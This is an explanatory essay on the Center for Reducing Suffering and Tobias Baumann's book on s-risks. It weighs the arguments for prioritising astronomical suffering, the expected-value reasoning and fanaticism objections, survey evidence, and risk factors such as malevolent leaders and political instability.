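# The Center for Reducing Suffering and Tobias Baumann's "Avoiding the Worst"

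## What are the Center for Reducing Suffering and "Avoiding the Worst"?

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is a small research charity that looks for the best ways to reduce severe suffering, above all in the long-term future. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020. In 2022, Baumann published *Avoiding the Worst: How to Prevent a Moral Catastrophe*, a short book about s-risks, which are risks that the future will contain suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has existed on Earth so far. He argues that preventing such outcomes deserves priority and proposes ways to do so.

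The charity and the book belong to a part of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists are longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. The charity's founders, Baumann and Vinding, also focus on the long-term future, but their first concern is suffering rather than human extinction or AI safety, which most longtermists put first.

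### The founders and their organisation

Baumann worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and researched cooperative AI at University College London, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page. He came to the subject through German-speaking effective altruists, and from the start he met arguments among them for giving suffering special weight. In a Q&A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum when CRS was new, he recalled that the idea "intuitively resonated" with him and that he could not point to a particular argument that had convinced him. Vinding, who has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen, wrote the companion books *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), *Reasoned Politics* (2022), *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022) and *Compassionate Purpose* (2026).

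Three of Baumann's essays on s-risks predate the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). *S-risks: An introduction* (Baumann, 2017) briefly explains the concept, *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the possible scenarios by their causes, and *Risk factors for s-risks* (Baumann, 2019) discusses the conditions that make them more likely or more severe. In November 2020, Baumann reported on the CRS blog that he and his colleagues had "officially set up" the organisation that year. The older essays are now on its website.

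In its strategic plan, the Center for Reducing Suffering states three values. The first is a focus on suffering: the primary goal is to reduce it, with particular attention to those who are worst off. The second is antispeciesism, the view that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it, so wild animals count, and possibly invertebrates and artificial beings too. The third is a long-term focus. The center argues that most of the effort should go toward the long-term future because suffering matters equally whenever it happens and the long-term future contains, in expectation, the vast majority of sentient beings. Someone could accept the first premise, which is moral, and still doubt the second, which is empirical.

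Suffering-focused ethics, the philosophy behind the first value, is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. It includes pluralist views, which also recognise other values, and views that do not judge acts by their consequences alone. Baumann therefore calls it a misconception that suffering-focused ethics is the same as negative utilitarianism, the view that one should simply minimise suffering, though outsiders often equate the two. Proponents disagree about whether happiness can make up for suffering. Some think enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, though the amount needed is large. Others hold a lexical view, on which certain very bad forms of suffering outweigh any amount of happiness, but enough happiness can make up for milder forms. Baumann answered an online poll by saying he would not accept a day of drowning in lava in return for any length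 of bliss, though he thought he would have answered differently about a single minute. There are also views on which happiness has value but nobody has a duty to create new happy beings, whereas creating miserable ones is plainly bad.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which has only a handful of people, sees three main obstacles to its work. Most people care too little about beings without political power, such as farmed animals. Long-term influence is hard because nobody gets reliable feedback on what an action will do in a century. Existing research on the long-term future mostly concerns existential risk or AI safety. CRS staff therefore want to start a research effort wider than their own, spanning many disciplines, and to share the results with effective altruists and animal advocates who might act on them. It does not matter much to them who does the research. They also try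 to build a community with sound norms, good contacts and more knowledge, so that people who work on suffering decades from now are better placed than anyone is today. They liken this to patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give it away later.

The plan is reasonable for people who admit to being very uncertain, but it is difficult to check. When asked what success would look like after ten years, Baumann described more thoughtful people sharing the concern, and a research project on s-risks with a foothold in academia or other social movements. He added that CRS had no procedures for measuring its impact. A reader replied that other groups, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk, an older organisation in the same field, could bring about the same outcome, so it would not show that CRS had achieved anything. That seems right, and the problem is worse when the benefits are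 decades away. CRS has since published an interactive online chart of its theory of change, last updated in December 2025, which gives a confidence level and a list of assumptions for every link. Outsiders can now inspect the reasoning, but they can't tell from it whether the plan is working.

CRS has a small budget. It is a tax-exempt charity under American law, according to Charity Navigator's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry, and is funded entirely by individual donors. In 2022 it received £171,067 and spent £101,866, almost all of it on salaries, according to its financial report for that year. In a funding appeal of November 2025, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) put its yearly budget at roughly $125,000 historically and at least $200,000 for 2026, as its team had grown from three people to seven. One commenter remarked that at some organisations this would be a single person's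 salary. A co-founder explained that many of the seven worked part-time, which made about five full-time equivalents, that pay was moderate, and that one founder needed no regular salary.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025*, an appeal dated 24 December 2025, sets a goal of $200,000 to support the equivalent of three full-time team members in 2026. That figure is what the target would pay for, not a count of staff, so it doesn't contradict the estimate of five for the work people were doing at the end of 2025. The 2026 version of the Center's team page lists the two founders, three colleagues, a communications consultant, a part-time writer and two advisors. Its *About us* page now includes advanced AI and expansion into space among the organization's main areas of work.

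### The book

Baumann announced *Avoiding the Worst* on 4 November 2022 in *New book on s-risks*, where he named longtermist effective altruists as his main audience. He felt that they somewhat neglected the prevention of s-risks, and no single comprehensive introduction existed. The book is about 100 pages long. The electronic edition and audiobook are free, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Download* page also offers a limited number of free printed copies.

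Its eleven chapters fall into three parts. The first two chapters explain what s-risks are, with one on technology and the size of the stakes and one on the types of s-risk. The middle part is about three increasingly narrow questions, which are whether to focus on the long-term future, then on reducing suffering, then on worst-case outcomes. It ends with a chapter on cognitive biases. The last five chapters are about what to do, and cover risk factors, moral advocacy, better politics, emerging technologies and long-term impact. This practical advice depends heavily on the chapters about the three questions, because a reader who answers "no" to any of them has less reason to accept it.

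Baumann's essays cover much of the same material. The 2022 revision of *A typology of s-risks* refers to "the previous chapter", so it is probably also the book's chapter on types. *Review of the book* (2023), by Mat Rozas of the University of Santiago de Compostela, is an outside account of the whole book. Rozas called the book groundbreaking and agreed with most of it, but objected to its central definition.

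### What counts as an s-risk

Rozas summarizes Baumann's definition of an s-risk as a risk that the future will hold "astronomical amounts of total suffering", more than there has ever been. Baumann specifies that this suffering would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, meaning a factor of at least hundreds or thousands, so factory farming does not qualify.

According to Rozas, Baumann describes two ways suffering could reach this scale. If humanity settles other planets, sentient beings could live throughout the galaxy. And if people learn to make artificial beings that can feel, they could produce them cheaply and in enormous numbers, for instance as experimental subjects. Both depend on technology that does not yet exist, and the second also requires artificial sentience to be possible. Baumann wrote in 2017 that most experts thought it was possible in theory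 but that it was "by no means a certainty".

Rozas finds the threshold too restrictive, because it is hard to say where an ordinary bad future ends and an s-risk begins, and because it excludes the industrial exploitation of animals. Rozas would rather speak of possible futures with "substantial" amounts of suffering. But "substantial" is no more precise than "astronomical", and the lower threshold would defeat the concept's purpose of singling out outcomes that involve far more suffering than exists now. Baumann had already conceded that the definition is vague. He wrote that s-risks can differ in severity by many orders of magnitude, which a single cut-off tends to hide. He saw no clear solution, but suggested that "preventing worst-case outcomes" might sometimes be the better phrase.

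The word "total" causes a different problem. Suppose a vast civilisation fills the universe and everyone in it leads a wonderful life, except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort. Rozas points out that, with enough individuals, the total discomfort is astronomical, so this near-paradise counts as a very serious s-risk. The example is a problem for the definition as Rozas reports it, but not for the wording on the Center for Reducing Suffering's own page, where the staff write of astronomical amounts of *intense* suffering. That wording adds a second vague threshold, this time for intensity.

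S-risks are easy to confuse with existential risks (x-risks), which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered plague that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not itself cause astronomical suffering, since nobody would be left to suffer. A civilisation's human members might also flourish while it exploited vast numbers of suffering artificial minds. Whether that civilisation had lost its potential depends on what one thinks the potential was for. The two categories overlap when a society falls into a terrible state from which it can never recover. In his forum thread, Baumann called "x-risk vs s-risk" perhaps a false dichotomy, because there are many more ways to improve the long-term future than those two categories cover.

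A dystopia need not be an s-risk either. Rozas cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are drugged, conditioned and mostly content. The novel is horrifying because of what they have lost, but it contains little agony. A dystopia could become an s-risk if it lasted long enough or spread far enough. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives the example of a worldwide authoritarian regime whose surveillance technology lets cruelty persist across generations.

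### How such suffering could come about

Baumann sorts s-risks by mechanism into incidental, agential and natural ones.

An incidental s-risk arises when suffering is a by-product of some other aim. The people responsible are indifferent to the suffering, or would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifices needed to do so. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example. Baumann noted in a 2025 post for the Center for Reducing Suffering that tens of billions of animals live and die in factory farms. Hardly anyone wants them to suffer, but consumers want cheap meat, and the cheapest way to produce it involves miserable conditions. Baumann concludes that technical capacity and indifference are enough to cause suffering on a huge scale, even without malice.

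He then asks how the same combination might affect artificial minds. They could be economically useful, easy to multiply, and so unlike us that people would struggle to empathise with them or even recognise that they felt anything. Baumann suggests that because animals evolved to learn from pain, engineers might find that artificial learners also do better with negative signals, and sufficiently complex learners might suffer from them. An advanced AI system might also run great numbers of simulated minds to study human psychology or predict what other agents will do. People might even create violent entertainment with sentient characters, who, unlike fictional ones, could be harmed.

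The comparison with farming has limits, some of which Baumann acknowledges. Technology can also remove the harm, as cultured meat may one day do for farmed animals. And by destroying wild habitats, human expansion may have reduced the suffering of wild animals, perhaps by more than farming has added. Baumann sets this last point aside, arguing that the effect was accidental and so is a poor guide to future technology. Factory farming is good evidence that the mechanism can operate for decades in societies that disapprove of cruelty, but much weaker evidence about how often new inventions will trigger it.

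Agential s-risks come from agents who intend harm. The simplest case is a sadistic dictator with advanced technology. Baumann also includes hatred between groups and the desire for revenge, with excessive criminal punishment as a present-day example of revenge. Some agents might cause harm deliberately without enjoying it. In an escalating war, for example, one side might threaten to bring about the worst outcome it can to make the other side yield, and the danger is that someone may carry out the threat.

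Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, and hunger, disease, injury and predation are common among them. If similar life existed on many planets, or spread through the cosmos by itself, that would be a natural s-risk. If humans spread it, for example by seeding other planets with ecosystems to make them habitable, Baumann would class the result as incidental, although the animals would suffer in the same way. He considers natural s-risks the least worrying, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale. His argument about wild animals therefore mainly concerns those that humans might take to other planets.

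S-risks of any of these types can also be known or unknown. People can already imagine the known ones, but can no more imagine the unknown ones than a medieval scholar could have imagined the atomic bomb. Baumann warns that all his examples together might cover only a small fraction of s-risks. He therefore keeps each scenario brief, so that readers don't think it likely just because it is vivid.

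He also separates influenceable s-risks, which someone could in principle prevent, from those that nobody can affect. Because the universe is expanding, some regions will always be out of reach, and he calls suffering there "lamentable but not worth our attention or effort". He adds in a footnote that, on some theories of rational choice, our decisions may still matter in places we cannot causally affect, if agents there reason in ways correlated with ours.

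S-risks also differ in whether they affect humans, other animals or artificial minds. Most of Baumann's examples involve animals or artificial minds. He expects people to neglect the danger more when the victims are not human, though he does not think human suffering matters less.

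## Why does Baumann give priority to preventing astronomical suffering, and does the argument hold?

Someone who puts s-risks first has to believe in giving priority to the long-term future, to suffering and to worst-case outcomes. Baumann discusses these beliefs as three questions in the middle of his book. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) gave reasons for and objections to each belief. He treated all three as matters of degree and endorsed only moderate versions.

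### The premises

Like the charity, Baumann argues for focusing on the long-term future on two grounds: suffering matters equally whenever it happens, and most sentient beings have probably yet to live. Hayden Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, cites an estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, about 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. He also cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that such figures make the expected number of future people very large.

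A large future population would not necessarily suffer, but Baumann (2017) gives several reasons to think the chance of an s-risk is not negligible. S-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, so the chance that at least one happens is higher than the chance of any particular one. The assumptions behind them are individually plausible: technology will probably keep advancing until people can settle space, it will make vast suffering easier to create, and those in power may not care enough about weaker beings. Technology and indifference have already combined to cause suffering on a smaller scale in factory farming.

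The first two reasons affect the probability in opposite ways. Ten independent routes with a chance of one in 10,000 each would give a total of about one in 1,000. But many of Baumann's routes need space settlement or artificial sentience, so they are not independent, and one discovery could rule out several of them. The assumptions, however, must all be true, and three independent assumptions with a one-in-ten chance each would all be true only one time in 1,000. Baumann also concedes in a note that advanced technology will make everything easier, including good things, so we can't infer harm from it without some account of people's motives.

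The last premise is that few people work on s-risks. Baumann therefore expects that some of the easiest and most valuable work remains undone. He qualifies this premise too. The problem is less neglected than it looks today if later generations will work on it, but they won't if they turn out not to care about the victims.

Baumann thinks people outside suffering-focused ethics should accept much of this. Rozas reports that the book appeals to total utilitarians, who add up all happiness and subtract all suffering, by arguing that any plausible view must care about reducing suffering. How much they should care depends partly on how much suffering they expect in the future. An optimist who expects little needs an unusually strong moral commitment to make reducing it the priority, while a pessimist can do so with quite ordinary values. Baumann adds that longtermists might also focus on s-risks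 if they accept the Asymmetry, the view that adding miserable lives makes the world worse but adding happy ones doesn't make it better.

In Sentientism's podcast interview *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, Baumann said it should be "fairly uncontroversial" that worst-case outcomes are worth preventing. That is uncontroversial, but it doesn't show that preventing them should come first. A total utilitarian still has to ask how much happiness the same money could create, and Baumann himself says this is the right comparison.

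### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative, apart from one. Count all the suffering on Earth this century as 1 unit, and suppose that an s-risk would involve 1,000,000 units. Rozas reports that Baumann puts the probability of s-risks no lower than 0.001. The expected suffering is then

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units.

Now suppose the chance is only one in a billion, but the catastrophe involves a trillion units:

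0.000000001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000 units.

The products are equal, but the second is much less persuasive because anyone can offset a smaller probability by imagining a bigger catastrophe, and no observation will contradict them. Setting a minimum probability prevents this, so a lot depends on whether 0.001 is reasonable.

Even then, the good that anyone can do is the 1,000 units multiplied by the share of the risk that effort can remove. If a research programme removes 1% of the risk, it prevents 10 expected units, ten times all the suffering of this century. If it removes one part in 100,000, it prevents 0.01 units, the same as a programme that relieves 1% of present suffering. If it removes less than that, the programme for present suffering does more good. Nobody has measured the share, and a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

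There is also reason to expect that anyone acting today will have only a tiny influence on a vast future, since Baumann points out that a vast number of other people will shape it too. He grants that, at first sight, this could exactly cancel out the astronomical stakes. In the example, suppose that effort which would relieve 1% of suffering now has only a millionth of that proportional effect on a future a million times larger. It then prevents 0.00001 expected units, a thousandth of what it could achieve today, because the two factors of a million cancel out and leave only the 0.001.

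Baumann replies that the generations are not equal, because we can influence our successors but they cannot influence us. If civilisation spreads through space, everyone in it will descend from the relatively few people alive around now. The reply is sound but gives no figure for the share. A lock-in, in which values or power structures become permanent, would strengthen it. The arithmetic cannot support a claim much stronger than Baumann's own conclusion, that further work on s-risks is valuable "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work".

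### Adding up pains and multiplying small chances

Rozas objects that the definition's threshold is too high and that enough very mild discomfort would pass it. These objections also matter for the arithmetic. The worked example adds up suffering across individuals, so enough slight pains could equal any number of tortured lives. Rozas considers looking at average well-being instead, or counting only lives in which the bad outweighs the good. He admits that both alternatives have unpalatable implications, but doubts that the total view has the least bad ones.

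The charity's own definition counts only intense suffering, which excludes slight pains but leaves open how to add up severe pains of different intensities. Max Daniel's definition, from the Center on Long-Term Risk talk *S-risks* (2017), requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. This avoids setting the threshold at a fixed multiple of past suffering, but makes it depend on how much future suffering one expects.

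Rozas's third objection concerns fanaticism. If we simply multiply values by probabilities, any chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome, however small, becomes the top priority. Most people find this very hard to accept. Rozas says that Baumann endorses this reasoning and overlooks the problem, though Rozas admits that nobody yet has a good alternative to expected value theory.

Baumann had touched on it in 2017, noting that people often dismiss an argument as "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager on the infinite rewards of believing in God, when it does not depend on tiny probabilities. In the podcast he said he "would not think of S-risks as a Pascal's mugging". In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for $100 and promises an infinite sum tomorrow. Because there is a minute chance that the promise is true, expected value seems to favour paying.

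The Center for Reducing Suffering's February 2026 essay *Non-Negligible* gives a longer defence along the same lines. One can refuse the mugger by ignoring extremely small probabilities, though any cut-off feels somewhat arbitrary. To argue that s-risks lie above any sensible cut-off, the essay repeats the points about many routes and known mechanisms and adds two more. The first is that new technology creates kinds of harm that earlier generations could not have imagined, such as radiation burns. The second is that in a large enough population, a disaster that affects only a tiny fraction could still be astronomical. Gregory Lewis's forum post *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million, which is a thousandth of Baumann's floor.

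So Rozas is objecting to a rule of choice, while Baumann and his colleagues are defending a number. If the number is right, they don't need the rule in its fanatical form. But the center's essay concedes that nobody can calculate the probability precisely, and its reasons make "not microscopic" plausible without establishing 0.001. There is a further difficulty for a donor, who needs the chance that their own contribution makes the difference. If the risk is one in 1,000 and a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of averting it, the product is one in a billion, far below Lewis's benchmark. (The same is true of many ordinary good causes with large numbers of contributors, such as voting, so it is not a decisive objection.)

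Rozas suggests that people who reject fanaticism can work on catastrophes that are more likely but less severe. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, written in late 2025, Baumann calls it "perfectly legitimate" to conclude, after careful thought, that s-risks are too unlikely or too intractable to be a top priority.

### Do the worst outcomes contain most of the suffering?

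The worked example favors the case for prioritizing s-risks because it compares an s-risk with the suffering of only one century. Baumann's 2020 essay describes three possible futures: one without severe suffering, one with about as much as now, and one with an s-risk. He argues that the difference between the second and third is much larger than the difference between the first and second, even after allowing for the s-risk's lower probability. But if the second future lasted for 1,000 centuries, it would contain 1,000 units of suffering, as many as the expected total from the s-risk. Someone who thought such a long future likely would have nearly as much reason to work on moderately bad futures.

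Baumann examined the question more formally in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021). He writes S(ω) for the amount of suffering in a possible future ω. Expected suffering is then the probability-weighted average of S over all futures. A strong version of the worst-case hypothesis would be that the worst 1% of futures account for more than half of expected suffering.

The answer depends on how suffering is distributed across possible futures. Baumann finds it plausible that future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful actors cooperate and what they value. That leads to a lognormal distribution, and how unequal it is depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of suffering. By the standard formula, the worst 1% of futures account for about 9% of expected suffering if σ = 1, about 37% if σ = 2, and about 75% if σ =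 3. Nobody knows σ, so this calculation can't settle the question.

Baumann therefore looked at other kinds of harm. War deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few wars account for a very large share of them, and natural disasters often follow a similar pattern. But it is not obvious that the worst crimes do the most harm overall. It is also unclear whether factory farming accounts for most of the suffering humans cause today, given industrial fishing and insect farming. He settled on devoting a significant fraction of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

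In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding disputes the inference that because harms are fat-tailed, we should focus on a few rare scenarios. Wealth in the United States is extremely unequal, but in 2007 the richest 1% owned 35% of it, well short of half. Word frequencies are even more skewed, with 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, making up half the text in a standard collection of American English. But 135 is many more than a few, and a plan to prevent that many sources of suffering would not be narrow.

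He also argues that some actions, such as building a movement, reduce many risks at once and so might prevent more suffering than working only on the few worst risks. And people who focus on one scenario are likely to pick the wrong one, since the worst may be something nobody has thought of. Vinding does not claim to have shown that the broad strategy is better, only that a fat tail doesn't rule it out. This seems right, and it weakens the case for working on any particular vivid catastrophe more than the case for reducing s-risks in general.

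### What surveys show about happy and miserable populations

Some of the dispute is about values, and experiments have tested what ordinary people think. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, participants considered a world of 1,000 people who were either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. On average, they said about 75% would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. In a second experiment, which used a numerical scale from −100 to +100, the figure for extreme happiness and extreme suffering was 72%.

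Participants may have thought torture was more intense than love, so the researchers told a third group that the happiness and suffering were mild and equal in intensity. The average fell to 62%, still above half, but the most common answer was 51%.

In another experiment, which matters more for s-risks, Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size. Some participants compared happy civilisations and others unhappy ones. They answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

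| Sizes compared | Mean rating, happy | Mean rating, unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

As the populations grew, participants lost interest in having more happy people, and at the largest size they slightly preferred fewer. Their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, Vinding infers that people on average find it more valuable to prevent a very large miserable population than to ensure a very large happy one. He expects this gap to persist, and perhaps widen, at astronomical scales, and suggests that democratic institutions would prioritize preventing worst-case outcomes if they represented their citizens. He acknowledges that the study didn't include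 astronomical populations and that worries about overcrowding may have affected the answers.

The inference is weaker than it looks because different participants rated the two cases, so no one compared preventing misery with creating happiness. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the same paper to support symmetry. When 157 participants considered adding one person to a world of neutral lives, they rated adding an extremely happy person about as good as adding an extremely unhappy person was bad. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding objects that MacAskill's summary fits only one question in the survey. That is fair, although Caviola and colleagues found the same symmetry when they asked another 369 people the same question.

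Reinstein summarised two evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, suspected that the wording produced the asymmetry in the first three experiments. He suggested also asking what mix would make a world *negative* overall, since people might demand a clear majority in that direction too. The other evaluator objected to presenting an average of very different moral views as what "people believe". In the forum discussion *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the study's authors warned against basing policy on such reactions, because most participants had never considered these questions and some changed their minds on reflection. The experiments show that concern about large miserable populations is common, but they are poor evidence for how a public would rank s-risks against other priorities.

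### Cluelessness

Someone who accepts the argument's values and probabilities may still doubt that anyone can tell which actions help. A campaign for animals might widen moral concern for centuries or provoke a lasting backlash, and its largest effects may be ones nobody has imagined. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* points out that humanity's overall effect is also uncertain if alien civilisations exist. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that such cluelessness undermines the reasons for working on effective altruist causes.

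Vinding replied that year in *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*. He doubts that we are completely clueless, but grants it for the sake of argument. Suppose someone gives 95% credence to a consequentialism that counts all effects, however far in the future, and 5% to one that counts only effects we can realistically assess. If they are clueless, the first gives them no guidance, so they can follow the second. In one of his toy models, which discounts later effects, 99% of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years.

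His second reply appeals to character. He argues that a general who can stop their soldiers from torturing people should do so, whatever the consequences in a million years, because a compassionate person would. Vinding thinks virtue can also require effectiveness, since saving 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive is more compassionate than saving ten.

These are good reasons to keep helping others, but they do little to support the argument about s-risks. That argument relies on the enormous stakes of the distant future, and someone who counts only the effects they can assess must leave out most of those stakes. The general's case is persuasive because the victims are in front of the general. Vinding's replies would justify work on s-risks only where someone can trace its benefits over a few decades or centuries. In 2020, Baumann reached a similar compromise, which was to aim for a better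 civilisation one or two centuries from now and hope that the improvement lasts.

### Would an empty world be better?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects to the values themselves. He warns against "valorizing" the void and argues that any adequate moral theory must recognise positive goods, because utopia is clearly better than an empty world. The Center for Reducing Suffering addressed this objection in January 2026 in *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?*, which describes suffering-focused ethics as making the reduction of suffering "a foremost priority". A pluralist who puts suffering first can still prefer a happy world to an empty one, but a strict negative utilitarian cannot rank even a utopia without suffering above an empty world.

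The objection does apply to the expected value calculation if one uses it alone. The worked example counts only suffering, so an empty future gets the best possible score, zero. By that measure, human extinction would look like a very effective way to prevent the s-risks that humans might cause. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering and extinction together, partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

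Baumann rejects that route. Asked on the podcast about antinatalism, the view that people should stop having children, he called it the "most nuclear option" and predicted an enormous backlash that would damage efforts to reduce suffering. He also said he would not go so far as to claim that only suffering matters. The prediction about a backlash is plausible, but it would not answer Chappell's objection if the public were indifferent. Allowing that other things may matter does answer the objection, but once happiness or survival also counts, the priority of s-risks depends on how much weight those other values receive.

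## What makes such outcomes more likely, and what could political reform do?

Because nobody can say which s-risk, if any, will happen, Baumann looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe without being s-risks themselves. In medicine, similarly, a doctor can advise a patient to exercise and stop smoking without predicting which disease the patient would otherwise get. The February 2019 version of Baumann's essay draws on disaster prevention instead. Inadequate government can increase the damage from a disaster by hampering the response, even though it does not cause any particular disaster.

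### The main factors

The most basic factor is the capacity to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Nobody has this capacity now, but advanced technology and space settlement could provide it. Capacity only increases how much is at stake, and the other factors affect how people use it.

One risk factor is a lack of prevention. People with enough power to stop an s-risk may be indifferent to the victims, as most consumers are to farmed animals. They may care but lack institutions that can act, for instance if no government will accept a burden that its rivals avoid. Campaigners may provoke a backlash that leads the public to associate the cause with people it dislikes. Or everyone may act too late. If a society builds its economy on suffering artificial minds, a ban will be much harder to pass than it would have been before anyone profited from them.

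Conflict and hostility are dangerous because people at war do things that neither side would want in peacetime, and because a threat to cause suffering is only useful against an opponent. Baumann suggests that strong defence may be worse than strong offence. Strong defence discourages invasion, but it also prevents outsiders from stopping a ruler who commits atrocities at home. If attack were easy, the prospect of retaliation might deter the ruler. This argument is good for atrocities within a territory but weaker for wars between territories, because easy attack rewards whoever strikes first. Nobody knows whether the worst suffering would come from secure tyrants or from escalating wars, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

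### Malevolent leaders

The remaining factor is malevolent people in power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe such people by four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration.
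- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's pain.

The traits overlap, and mild versions are common. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" only for people in whom at least some of these traits are very strong.

Their main evidence is historical. Hitler, Mao and Stalin all showed such traits and were directly involved in some of the greatest atrocities in history. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler had the deaths of the 1944 plotters filmed. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm, which suggests that personality matters independently of ideology. In the worst scenario, advanced technology lets a person like Stalin take control of the whole world and keep it, perhaps by living indefinitely, with nobody left to restrain the dictator's sadism.

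These are only a handful of cases, and Althaus and Baumann point out many of the problems themselves. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Power may corrupt people who were fairly ordinary when they gained it. Extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as war between great powers, "fairly weak". Althaus and Baumann study personality anyway because tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies or work for the rule of law, so the best opportunities in those areas have probably been taken. This argument can hold even if personality is not the main cause of atrocities.

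Althaus and Baumann's leading proposal is a test for malevolence that candidates for powerful positions cannot cheat. People can fool today's questionnaires and interviews by lying, and malevolent people with good self-control rarely come to the attention of psychiatrists or courts. Even experienced politicians can misjudge character. Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Truman believed Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former colleagues, checking backgrounds thoroughly and, one day, perhaps measuring how a candidate's brain responds to the sight of pain.

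Because malevolent people are rare, even an accurate test could fail more harmless people than malevolent ones. If, for example, 10 of 1,000 candidates were malevolent, a test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag nine malevolent candidates and about 50 harmless ones. A party with plenty of good applicants might accept those errors. A bigger danger, which Althaus and Baumann acknowledge, is that a government could use such a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

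Althaus and Baumann are even more cautious about genetics. Genes account for perhaps 30 to 50% of the variation in adult personality, so parents might one day be able to avoid choosing embryos with the highest genetic scores for these traits. They do not advocate genetic enhancement and think public campaigning for such selection would be premature. A totalitarian state could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness.

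Althaus and Baumann's political suggestions are more conventional. Revolutions and instability favour ruthless people, so stable democracy and less combative politics should help. Having more women in office might also help, because these traits are significantly more common among men. But they concede that many of the most promising safeguards, such as the separation of powers, already exist. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours writes in *Risks from malevolent actors* that work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

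### How the factors combine

The factors probably make one another worse. A sadist without advanced technology can reach only so many victims, and a peaceful society may be able to control inventions that would be disastrous in a divided one. Suppose, for illustration, that either of two factors alone brings a 1% chance of an s-risk, and both together bring 5%. Removing one factor when both are present then lowers the risk by four percentage points, whereas it would lower it by only one if the risks simply added up. Reducing a factor is therefore worth most in a world that also has others.

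Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, concludes that it is best to keep many factors at fairly safe levels rather than try to eliminate any one of them. Compounding alone does not imply this. If the 5% risk in the earlier example is proportional to the strength of one factor multiplied by the strength of the other, halving both factors cuts the risk to a quarter, 1.25%. Cutting one factor to a quarter and ignoring the other has the same effect, and eliminating one would remove the risk. Spreading the effort is better only on the further assumption that the early reductions in each factor are easier than the later ones, which is plausible in politics, as it is in health.

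The comparison with medicine fails on evidence. Doctors know roughly how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer because researchers have followed large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody has observed an s-risk occur, so nobody can estimate how much each factor contributes, or whether the 5% should be 2% or 50%. Baumann has to rely on reasoning about mechanisms and on smaller catastrophes, such as wars, dictatorships and factory farming. These suggest that hostility between great powers is a bad sign, but they don't show which factors matter most, which someone with a limited budget needs to know.

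### Improving democracy

Politics affects several of the factors at once, since it determines who holds power, how conflicts end and whether anyone acts on a warning. In a 2020 overview of possible reforms, Baumann suggested aiming for something like a society that works well in 2100. He worried about polarisation, poor decisions by public institutions and neglect of the long term. But he thought existing democracies might be quite good overall, in which case the greater danger is that they will deteriorate badly and permanently. A dictator is the most obvious way for that to happen, but not the only one. He noted that the feudal power structure stayed stable for a long time even as individual kings came and went. He also doubted that every totalitarian regime would be a large s-risk, because the danger may come mostly from extremist ideologies that make conflicts worse.

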